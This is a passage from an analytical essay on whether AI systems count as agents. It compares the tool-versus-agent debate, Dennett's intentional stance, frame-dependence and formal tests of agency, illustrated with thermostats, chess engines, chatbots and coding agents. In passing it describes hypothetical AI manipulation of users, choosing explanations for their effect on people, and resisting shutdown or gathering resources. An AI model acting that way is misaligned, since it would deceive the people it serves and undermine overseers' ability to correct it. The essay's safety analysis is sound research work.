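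Developers could improve their judgement by recording whether they think each new system is an agent, then testing how it behaves when it has a chance to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Over many systems, they would learn which cues predict trouble. This would provide the trial and error that McCluskey thought necessary, before the stakes were high. Without something like it, developers' sense of what counts as an agent is closer to an untested opinion than to the skill of recognising a face.

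### Google Maps and the tool–agent debate

The hope that programmers can tell agents from other software predates Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another, and Google Maps has no goal that tricking the user into accepting a route would serve.

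Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose which version to build wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation, and that even a very general AI could run as a tool.

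This test is simpler than McCluskey's because a programmer can apply it by reading the last step of the code. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. The essay also lists ways a system that only answers questions could do better by influencing the world, such as manipulating users into asking easier questions.

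Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, made a related objection in his reply to Karnofsky. He argued that much of the difficulty lies in the innocent-sounding step of showing people the answer. The full reasons for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of positions, and a superhuman planner would likewise have to select what to tell its user. To explain itself well, it would need to model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and so choose its words by their effects. In one example from the debate, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease cheaply. A system that scores well for accurate predictions might tell the patient that they will soon die, and the patient's despair could make the prediction come true.

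Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view of ordinary software, pointing out that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without first proposing the action to anyone.

The objection about explanations is much stronger against a tool that works out how best to present its answers than against one that prints them in a format a programmer fixed in advance, as Google Maps largely does. A more practical weakness of Karnofsky's test is that its answer can easily change. System administrators often write a script that reports what needs doing and, once they trust it, let it do the work itself. Replacing "display" with "execute" may take one line of code. Chess suggests that people will often want to make that change. McCluskey recalls that teams of humans and computers did well at chess for about a decade, until the human became mostly a liability. He took this as evidence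 that human-supervised services would be a stopgap.

### Three criteria applied to the seven cases

Researchers have since proposed criteria that go beyond the final step. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested one in a comment on evhub's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The post describes "microscope AI", a system that people train to study what it has learned, not to have it act. Byrnes argued that the important safety feature of such a system is that it does not model the downstream consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. He thought no agent could have this feature, because vacuuming a floor, for example, requires modelling what one's movements will do. That goes too far, since a simple robot vacuum can cover a floor by turning whenever it bumps into something. But the criterion does answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a system that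 never predicts how people will react to its answers cannot choose answers for the reactions they produce.

Even Byrnes found the criterion hard to apply. In an earlier post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he had proposed a system whose world model contains no concept of "me". His first example was any program that takes an input, performs a fixed computation and returns an output, but he then added a note that the example was wrong. He also withdrew his confidence in another example, an idealised prediction machine, after a critic challenged it. The critic did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether a system would meet the criterion. Byrnes corrected his own classifications, as a good judge should, but he did so in response to arguments rather than by observing how a system behaved.

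Byrnes later argued in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* that even a system trained only to predict could become manipulative if its later inputs depended on its earlier outputs, as they do in any conversation. He then added a note to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* saying he was no longer excited about this line of research. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he was still looking for a convincing argument that pure predictors would stay safe, though he was optimistic that one existed.

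A 2023 *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", by a researcher who writes as porby, proposes another criterion. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its behaviour depends on its input, as if it valued only giving the right output for each input. Porby illustrates this with two bots joined by a switch, one that does nothing and one that tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The combined system has no unconditional preference for disaster, because its behaviour depends on the switch. Since such a system could still be dangerous, the definition also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour have a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser that people cannot correct. Porby thinks language models trained purely to predict text come close to meeting both conditions, with the prompt acting as a switch that has a vast number of positions,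 almost all of them harmless.

Porby accepts that a goal-agnostic system can be a rational agent in the economist's sense, so goal agnosticism is not quite the same as being a non-agent. But its opposite, having unconditional preferences about the world, is close to what safety researchers fear in agents.

The table shows how the three criteria classify the seven test cases. "Yes" means the system is an agent by that criterion. McCluskey, Byrnes and porby discussed only some of these cases, so most of the verdicts come from applying their criteria to new cases.

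| System | Broad goals | Models the consequences of its outputs | Unconditional preferences about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Unclear |
| Translation service | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | No | No | Probably |
| Chess engine | No | Yes, within the game | Unclear |
| Chatbot | Usually not | Unclear | Mostly not |
| Coding agent | Usually not | Yes | Depends what counts as the system |
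| Share-price maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three criteria give the same clear answer only for the translation service and the share-price maximiser, which are close to McCluskey's original examples. The thermostat and the bacterium are awkward cases for porby's criterion. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby says that dogs and humans have preferences about the state of the world. A bacterium that heads for food wherever it is placed seems to have such preferences too. A thermostat fixed at 20 degrees might as well, although if it has a dial, its preference is conditional on the setting. Neither the bacterium nor the thermostat has broad goals or predicts anything.

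The definitions differ more sharply on the chess engine. McCluskey's definition makes it a very weak agent at most, because its goal covers only one board and one game, yet he wrote in his 2022 post that chess programs were probably "using their agency appropriately". It is plainly an agent by Byrnes's criterion, because it plays by working out what follows from each move. By Porby's criterion, the answer depends on whether the board counts as part of the outside world. McCluskey noticed a similar ambiguity in talk of AIs that care only about a simulated environment, since that environment could be an abstract realm like arithmetic or a special place within our own world.

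A chatbot is hard to classify without knowing how its developers trained it. Porby suspects that the additional training used to make chatbots such as GPT-4 moves them slightly away from goal agnosticism, and expects more trouble from heavy training on distant, infrequent rewards. A chatbot like XiaoIce, trained to make conversations last, might well learn to predict how its replies will affect the user. Byrnes would then count it as an agent, and McCluskey might too if its aim extended over months.

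Part of the disagreement about the coding agent disappears once people say what they are classifying. Porby insists on specifying the boundaries of the system in question. The language model by itself may have no settled preferences, while the same model inside a scaffold, with a bug to fix, does prefer some states of the files to others. Two developers who seem to disagree may simply be classifying different systems, and a short conversation would settle the matter, much as McCluskey expected.

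Breadth and the modelling of consequences are different properties that matter for different risks, so no conversation of that kind will reconcile them. A developer worried about manipulation has reason to prefer Byrnes's criterion, and one worried about a system that accumulates resources for years has reason to prefer McCluskey's. Suppose a company gives a coding agent one fault to repair on Monday, then responsibility for all the company's software for the next five years on Tuesday. The system becomes much more of an agent on Tuesday by McCluskey's criterion, but it was already an agent on Monday by Byrnes's.

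## The view that agency is a way of describing a system

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that calling a system an agent is a way of describing it. On this view, two developers could disagree about whether a company's software became an agent on Monday or on Tuesday without either being wrong. Similarly, one map can show a city as a dot and another can show it as a network of streets. Neither is the true map, but the one with streets is more useful to someone looking for the station.

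### Three ways to predict what something will do

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

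An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this with each other constantly, and Dennett thinks it also works on clams, chess computers and thermostats. A player who has never seen a chess computer's code can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

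He makes the controversial claim that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably and richly predictable in this way. This seems to imply that everything has them, a problem he raises himself. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, and this correctly predicts that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because the description gives no predictive power that people lacked before. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and they chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

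This answer could make agency depend on the observer's ignorance, since an engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to credit it with beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Dennett replied that the Martians could still miss a regularity that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they could calculate the exact motions of his fingers without seeing that countless other motions would have placed the same order.

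Nozick's objection also bears on McCluskey's hope. Developers can often predict a program's behaviour from its design, while a customer can only guess at its goals. If agency depended on what each observer needed to predict the program, the customer could be right to call it an agent and the developer right to deny it. The program might also stop being an agent once someone found a better way to analyse it. Dennett's reply avoids these problems because the regularity exists for both observers.

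Daniel Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a thermostat, gradually made more complex, begins to have beliefs. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are hardly about heat. An engineer could give it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it becomes suited to fewer other jobs, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about the room it heats.

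### Better and worse descriptions

Even if agency is a matter of description, people can't describe systems however they like, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains why. Suppose a picture is made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with alternating black and white bars ten dots wide. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the instruction "ten black, ten white, repeat", with a list of any dots that don't fit, can take far fewer. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine exceptions would add about 90. If random noise flipped half the dots, the list would be so long that the instruction saved nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

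Dennett applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with two lit neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three turns on, and any other cell turns off. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's future perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. One who realised it was playing chess could look for White's best move instead. This shortcut sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett contrasts it with astrology, whose believers also see patterns everywhere. He notes that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

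More than one pattern can be real, however. Two people may interpret a friend's beliefs and desires slightly differently, predict her behavior equally well, and still disagree about what she will do when faced with a momentous decision. Whoever turns out to be wrong can treat the error as noise, as the other did after an earlier mistake. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them understood her. Two developers could likewise have equally successful accounts of what a chatbot wants that differ only in rare situations. This difference would matter because safety decisions often depend on rare situations.

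Some philosophers want a stricter test. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how beliefs and desires relate to the physical levels beneath them. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition, under which talk of goals is justified when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, meets the condition. A thermostat seems to fail it, since one mechanism explains why it closes the switch each time. Developers could apply this test by looking inside the machine, so the result would depend less on what a particular observer finds helpful.

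Safety researchers have a more practical objection. They want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, such as when it first has a real chance to prevent its own shutdown. Success in predicting its ordinary behaviour from its goals is only weak evidence about that, because behaviour in new situations depends heavily on what is inside the system. Dennett thinks it is beyond doubt that beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in behaviour, but he leaves open whether a matching pattern exists inside the brain. Other researchers have tried to make the intentional stance more rigorous by turning it into a calculation, but even a precise score would be weak evidence about new situations if it came only from past behaviour.

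### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices that facts about the system do not settle. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They start from four widely used conditions for agency. An agent must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

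The most familiar problem is where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. Similarly, a software agent that learns could include its entire neural network or only the last few layers, with the rest counted as part of the environment. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that in a simple program, written as a single series of instructions, it may be unclear which lines are the agent and which are its environment.

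Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on how an observer divides up the causes. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be acting, while a bird that flaps its wings does. Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a diagram of causes and effects, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system may count as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

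Goals are harder still, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its aim. Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this problem. Researchers score a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, by the total reward it can expect:

V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E means the expected value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is always zero, V(π) is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that a system has a meaningful goal. An observer needs some further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help with prediction. Judging how well a system pursues a goal also requires choosing how to score it.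 In *Intelligent Agents*, a robot that shuttles between two squares and sucks up any dirt is rational if only clean squares earn points, but does badly if it loses a point for every move.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting the two stays the same, so a thermostat adapts only if a change in output is enough. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a system to adjust its behaviour when its model of outcomes changes, and concludes that a thermostat doesn't adapt because its thresholds are fixed.

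These examples show that we must make some choices before we can judge whether a system is an agent. Abel and colleagues make the much stronger claim that these choices are arbitrary, but they offer neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. Some options can be better than others even when the choice is open. For example, a frame in which a rock has the goal of rolling downhill fails because, like the lectern example, it predicts nothing new. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a basis for choosing between frames, which would restore much of the objectivity that Dennett wanted.

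### A calculator inside a planner

A calculator shows how much depends on the boundary. Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to choose routes for its vans. The program sends the times of each route's three legs to a calculator, reads back the totals, and dispatches the van along the quickest route. The northern route normally takes 35 + 20 + 15 = 70 minutes and the southern route takes 40 + 25 + 20 = 85, so the van goes north. Then a bridge closes, which raises the northern route's middle leg to 50 minutes and its total to 100, so the van goes south.

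If the boundary includes only the calculator, there is no agent. The calculator adds numbers, and would add them the same way if the firm wanted the slowest route. If the boundary includes the calculator, the program and the dispatch system, the whole system chooses actions for their consequences and changes its choice when the roads change. We can predict what it will do in a city where nobody has tested it by assuming that it wants the van to arrive quickly. If the boundary includes only the program and the dispatch system, the calculator is a tool that the agent uses, like Bohr's stick. If a manager reads the program's recommendation and sends the van, the program alone is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but the program and the manager together are still an agent.

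*A Phylogeny of Agents* describes an ant colony that finds a new path whenever something blocks the old one, although each ant follows simple rules about scent trails and obstacles.

One could object that the delivery system and the calculator are different objects, so it isn't contradictory to call the first an agent and the second a non-agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their case also rests on the other three conditions. The objection seems right about the calculator, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a commercial product rarely has only one plausible boundary, as with the language model and its scaffold.

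### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, regardless of what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons. "Weed" is not, because gardeners call a plant a weed when they don't want it there. The philosopher SJ Beard counts agency among the useful constructs, along with weeds and money, in *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026). Human behaviour comes from a messy mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and Beard thinks language models playing a character are just as messy.

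Beard worries that people who treat agents as a fundamentally separate kind of thing also tend to assume that there is an ideal agent, which maximises a single scale of value, and that real agents are imperfect versions of it. Beard disputes the usual argument for that ideal, partly because the argument requires an agent to be able to rank every pair of options. Agency could instead keep building up from simpler abilities, such as modelling oneself and processing information, without approaching any ideal.

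In the comments below the essay, Beard traces the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, with the same memories. Parfit thought that once people know those facts, there is no further fact about whether the copy is the same person. "Same person" is a convenient summary that works well in ordinary life and fails in strange cases. Beard thinks that "agent" is a similar summary of facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. It works well when people deal with other people, but it may mislead them about AI.

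One commenter replied that a concept is a natural kind if it is useful in science. By that standard, agency qualifies as well as many concepts in biology do. Beard used a stricter standard, which requires either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to some extent, but granted that "natural kind" may not itself be a natural kind. Much of this disagreement is therefore about what "natural kind" means, which matters little to developers. They could work with a concept that is useful but not a natural kind, if they all applied it in the same way.

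Another, more substantial reply is that evolution and reinforcement learning both favour systems that achieve things, which makes agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can sense, move and handle objects. The commenter agreed that real agents are loose bundles of learned habits, far from ideal maximisers. Beard accepted that some goal-directedness is likely to emerge, but warned against exaggerating how strongly either process optimises, since evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough. This reply bases agency on how systems come about, which counts against the idea that it is only in the observer's mind. However, it does not provide a sharp boundary, because the same processes also produce many systems that are only partly successful.

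Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a middle position. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, but they form what the paper calls a "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum that maps a room both have some of these capacities. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it traces the same path as the larva. This is a good answer to the view that everything is equally an agent under some description, because the larva would correct its course after a disturbance and the sand would not.

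Beard adds that the way people describe AI systems may change them, which is not true of most other things people describe. The physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, which was useful advice but did not change the uranium. If people constantly describe AI systems as single-minded pursuers of goals, however, those descriptions may enter the training data or influence how developers train the next system, and so help to make later systems fit the description.

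### What developers would have to fix

A verdict can depend on a frame and still be one that everybody accepts. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, yet drivers and police rarely argue about this, because they all measure it against the road. Developers would need a similar convention for agency, and they would have to settle at least four things before looking at a particular product:

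- **The boundary.** They could classify the model alone, or the model with its prompt, memory, tools and any other services it can call. For safety, it makes sense to include everything that helps determine what the system does in the world.
- **The purpose.** Someone who wants to know whether a system will resist a shutdown needs different evidence from someone who wants to know who should pay for an accident.
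- **What counts as a goal and as adaptation.** A simple rule would ignore any goal that doesn't improve predictions, which would exclude the rock and the lectern.
- **The comparison.** They would have to agree on which situations to test, how much error to allow, and how good the rival prediction from the system's design has to be before talk of goals becomes unnecessary.

After that, two developers who disagreed could test their predictions against each other. The label "agent" would also be more informative than a cut-off on a list of scores, because it would mean that thinking about the system's goals helps predict what it does. But their agreement would depend partly on a convention, and a different purpose could justify a different one.

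Companies should not be free to choose the frame for their own products, because they could easily avoid rules about agents by drawing the boundary around the model alone. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings. They argue that companies may also gain by persuading the public that a model is an agent, because blame can then shift from the company to the model. A company could even do both, telling a regulator that its product is only a tool and telling a court that it is an independent agent.

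### The seven cases

On this view, the questions to ask about each test case are how much describing the system in terms of goals helps to predict what it does, and which choice would change that answer.

| System | How much talk of goals helps | Choice that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly at all for anyone who knows the mechanism | Whether any change in output counts as adaptation |
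| Translation service | Little | Whether the boundary includes the company that retrains it |
| Bacterium | Somewhat, since "it seeks food" sums up many different paths | Whether a fixed response can count as pursuing a goal |
| Chess engine | A great deal during a game | Whether the predictions concern anything beyond the board |
| Chatbot | It varies with training and prompt | Whether the boundary includes the prompt, memory and tools |
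| Coding agent | A great deal while it has a task | Whether the boundary includes the scaffold |
| Share-price maximiser | A great deal, in almost any situation | Only a boundary around its separate parts |

The share-price maximiser is the clearest case, because it is an agent under every sensible description that includes the whole system. The translation service is almost as clearly not an agent, but only if the system's boundary is drawn closely around it. A company that repeatedly retrains its translator to increase sales is pursuing a goal, and the translator is one of the means.

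Chatbots would take the most work to classify. Chai and Railton rank early versions of ChatGPT low in agency because they only reacted to prompts, and later systems higher because they can look up film times, consider a user's tastes and buy a ticket. The same model can behave either way depending on its settings, so even developers who had agreed on a frame would have to classify each configuration separately.

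## The view that agency can be tested formally

McCluskey expected that someone would find a rigorous way to separate narrow goals from broad ones. Several research groups have tried to do something similar for agency by designing tests that use observations or experiments to produce a verdict or a score. Two developers who disagreed about whether a product is an agent could run such a test instead of comparing intuitions. Three of these tests build on Dennett's idea that talk of goals is justified when it helps to explain or predict behaviour. Their calculations are quite different, so they can give different results for the same system.

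### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a four-step test that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is that the system is a device, which responds to its inputs according to some fixed rule. The other is that it is an agent, which chooses the actions that best serve some goal.

1. Record what the system observed and what it did at each moment.
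2. Work out how probable those actions would be if the system were a device. Nobody knows which rule the device follows, so this figure, D, is an average over many possible rules.
3. Work out how probable the same actions would be if the system were an agent. This figure, G, is an average over a list of candidate goals, and it allows for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.
4. Combine the two with Bayes' rule, treating both explanations as equally likely at the start:

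P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

The device explanation doesn't always win, even though some rule will fit any behaviour, because its score is an average over a very large number of rules. In the paper's experiment, a device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion rules, and only a few of them fit any particular path well. There are only four candidate goals, so a goal that accounts for a long and varied path quickly scores higher than the device explanation.

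The experiment uses a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The researchers moved a triangle around the grid and calculated how well each explanation predicted its path. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
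| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. The path is therefore about 940 (e^6.85) times more probable under the agent explanation, which gives a probability of about 99.9% that the triangle is an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent explanation still fits much better because the blue balloon is so hard to reach by accident. Neither explanation predicts the random path well, but the test has no third option, so it assigns a probability of 92% to the triangle being a device.

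For the path that changes direction, the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The agent score of 30.30 comes from a model in which agents occasionally switch goals. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the score rises to 92.14 and the test classifies the triangle as a device. The list of goals matters just as much. If the triangle ran in circles because it was guarding something, the test would still classify it as a device, because guarding is not on the list.

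Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that needs no hand-picked list of rules. It considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives shorter rules more weight. Nobody can calculate this weighted average exactly. One of the rules could also be a complete planning program with a goal inside it, so any agent can be described as a device with only a fixed penalty for the rule's extra length. Favouring rules that run quickly makes the calculation more feasible, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation is not penalised for the time planning takes. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

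They did not run the test on any commercial system, though they discuss a few examples informally. They think a thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Their most surprising example is AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that proposes a move directly from the current position and can play well without looking ahead. They think there is a strong case for describing it in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The test may therefore not detect the property that worries some safety researchers, which is choosing actions for their consequences.

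### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A firm meets this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water does not, since it would stay the same shape if someone widened the pipe. A test based only on what the rock does could wrongly classify it as an agent with the goal of stopping the flow.

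The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

The test separates two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single run, such as the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables, here p, q and the mouse's decision rule, describe the rules behind those events. An experimenter intervenes on an object-level variable by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left in one run, and on a mechanism variable by changing the ice for every run and giving the mouse time to learn about the change.

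The mouse should start by going right, because its chance of getting the cheese is

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right
- 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it tries to go left

If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two figures swap. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will go left. The same thing happens if the experimenter keeps q at its original value and lowers p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. In both cases, the mouse changes its decision rule because the world works differently, which is the sign of an agent.

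Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it goes, and the mouse then stops responding to the cheese's location as well, it must have been responding because of what its choice would achieve. The full procedure repeats such experiments for every variable, changing one mechanism at a time and holding the others fixed. It produces a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve, so the result is yes or no rather than a matter of degree.

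Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram will be correct if certain demanding conditions hold. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to alter each mechanism however they like. The proof also assumes that only decisions respond to changes in the way the test detects, which comes close to assuming no false positives. Real AI systems often respond badly to new circumstances, so a failure to adapt could reflect a lack of skill or information rather than a lack of goals.

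The procedure also makes mistakes in some interactions between agents. For example, it treats a person and a robot as one agent if they share exactly the same goal. This would usually be wrong, but it might help with Drexler's worry that services could combine into an agent, because a group of services that all adapted to serve one objective would show up as a single agent.

An example about recommendation systems shows why the experiments can be worth the trouble. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. A diagram of the design seemed to confirm that it was safe. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would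 the system's behaviour. The system would therefore be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which developers who relied on the original diagram would have missed.

Humans are clearly agents by this test, because they usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, when an AI system learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

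Language models complicate this verdict because they can adapt to what they read even though their weights stay fixed. A developer could test this by swapping the effects of two commands, either telling a coding agent about the swap or letting it find out by using them, and checking whether it switches the commands to match. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on the same definition but treats agency as a matter of degree. It counts a language model's use of context as a basic form of adaptation, below that of a robotic gripper that updates its own settings when a grip fails. It also ranks language models below self-driving cars at representing the effects of actions, on the grounds that they hold only correlations between prompts and responses. The paper supports these rankings with arguments, not experiments, and the second looks doubtful for a coding agent that runs its code to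 see what happens.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables is partly arbitrary. They show that one can draw the same mouse with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the earlier procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included. Their own measure avoids the distinction and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It is based on how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

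The assumption needs some care, because real agents make mistakes. The measure therefore uses a whole family of predictions, one for each level of competence. Each prediction assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does at its goal. For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. P_β(action) is the probability that the goal-based prediction assigns to the action the system actually took, and 1/n is the probability that a random guess would assign to it. E is the average over the situations the system meets. β represents competence. When β is zero, the prediction is no better than chance. When β is high, the system is predicted to take the best action nearly every time, and when β is negative, it is predicted to avoid its goal. For a series of decisions, the terms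 are added together.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and can go either way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The prediction that it will go towards the cheese then has probability

P_β(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 3, or about 1.10, which makes this probability exactly 0.9. The score is

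0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the 100% and 80% cases, and the same formula gives the others.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best value of β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0.693 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.193 |
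| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.368 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that finds it 90% of the time, because avoiding cheese so reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. Anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The measure has other sensible properties. Doubling every payoff leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect. An analyst who doesn't know the goal can try a class of goals and keep the highest score. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow's events as for goals about next week's. A tester might therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome.

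MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which a program has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind blows it about. When the program acted at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for its intended goal. The score dropped to 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 80%. In a second experiment, they made the target larger for programs that always acted optimally. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed, and the score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

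The score therefore measures evidence, and it depends on the task as well as the system. A larger task gives more opportunities to collect evidence, so a score of 37.8 in CliffWorld does not mean that program is fifty times as much of an agent as the mouse. Two nearly identical programs can receive very different scores if one different move at the start sends them to different parts of the grid.

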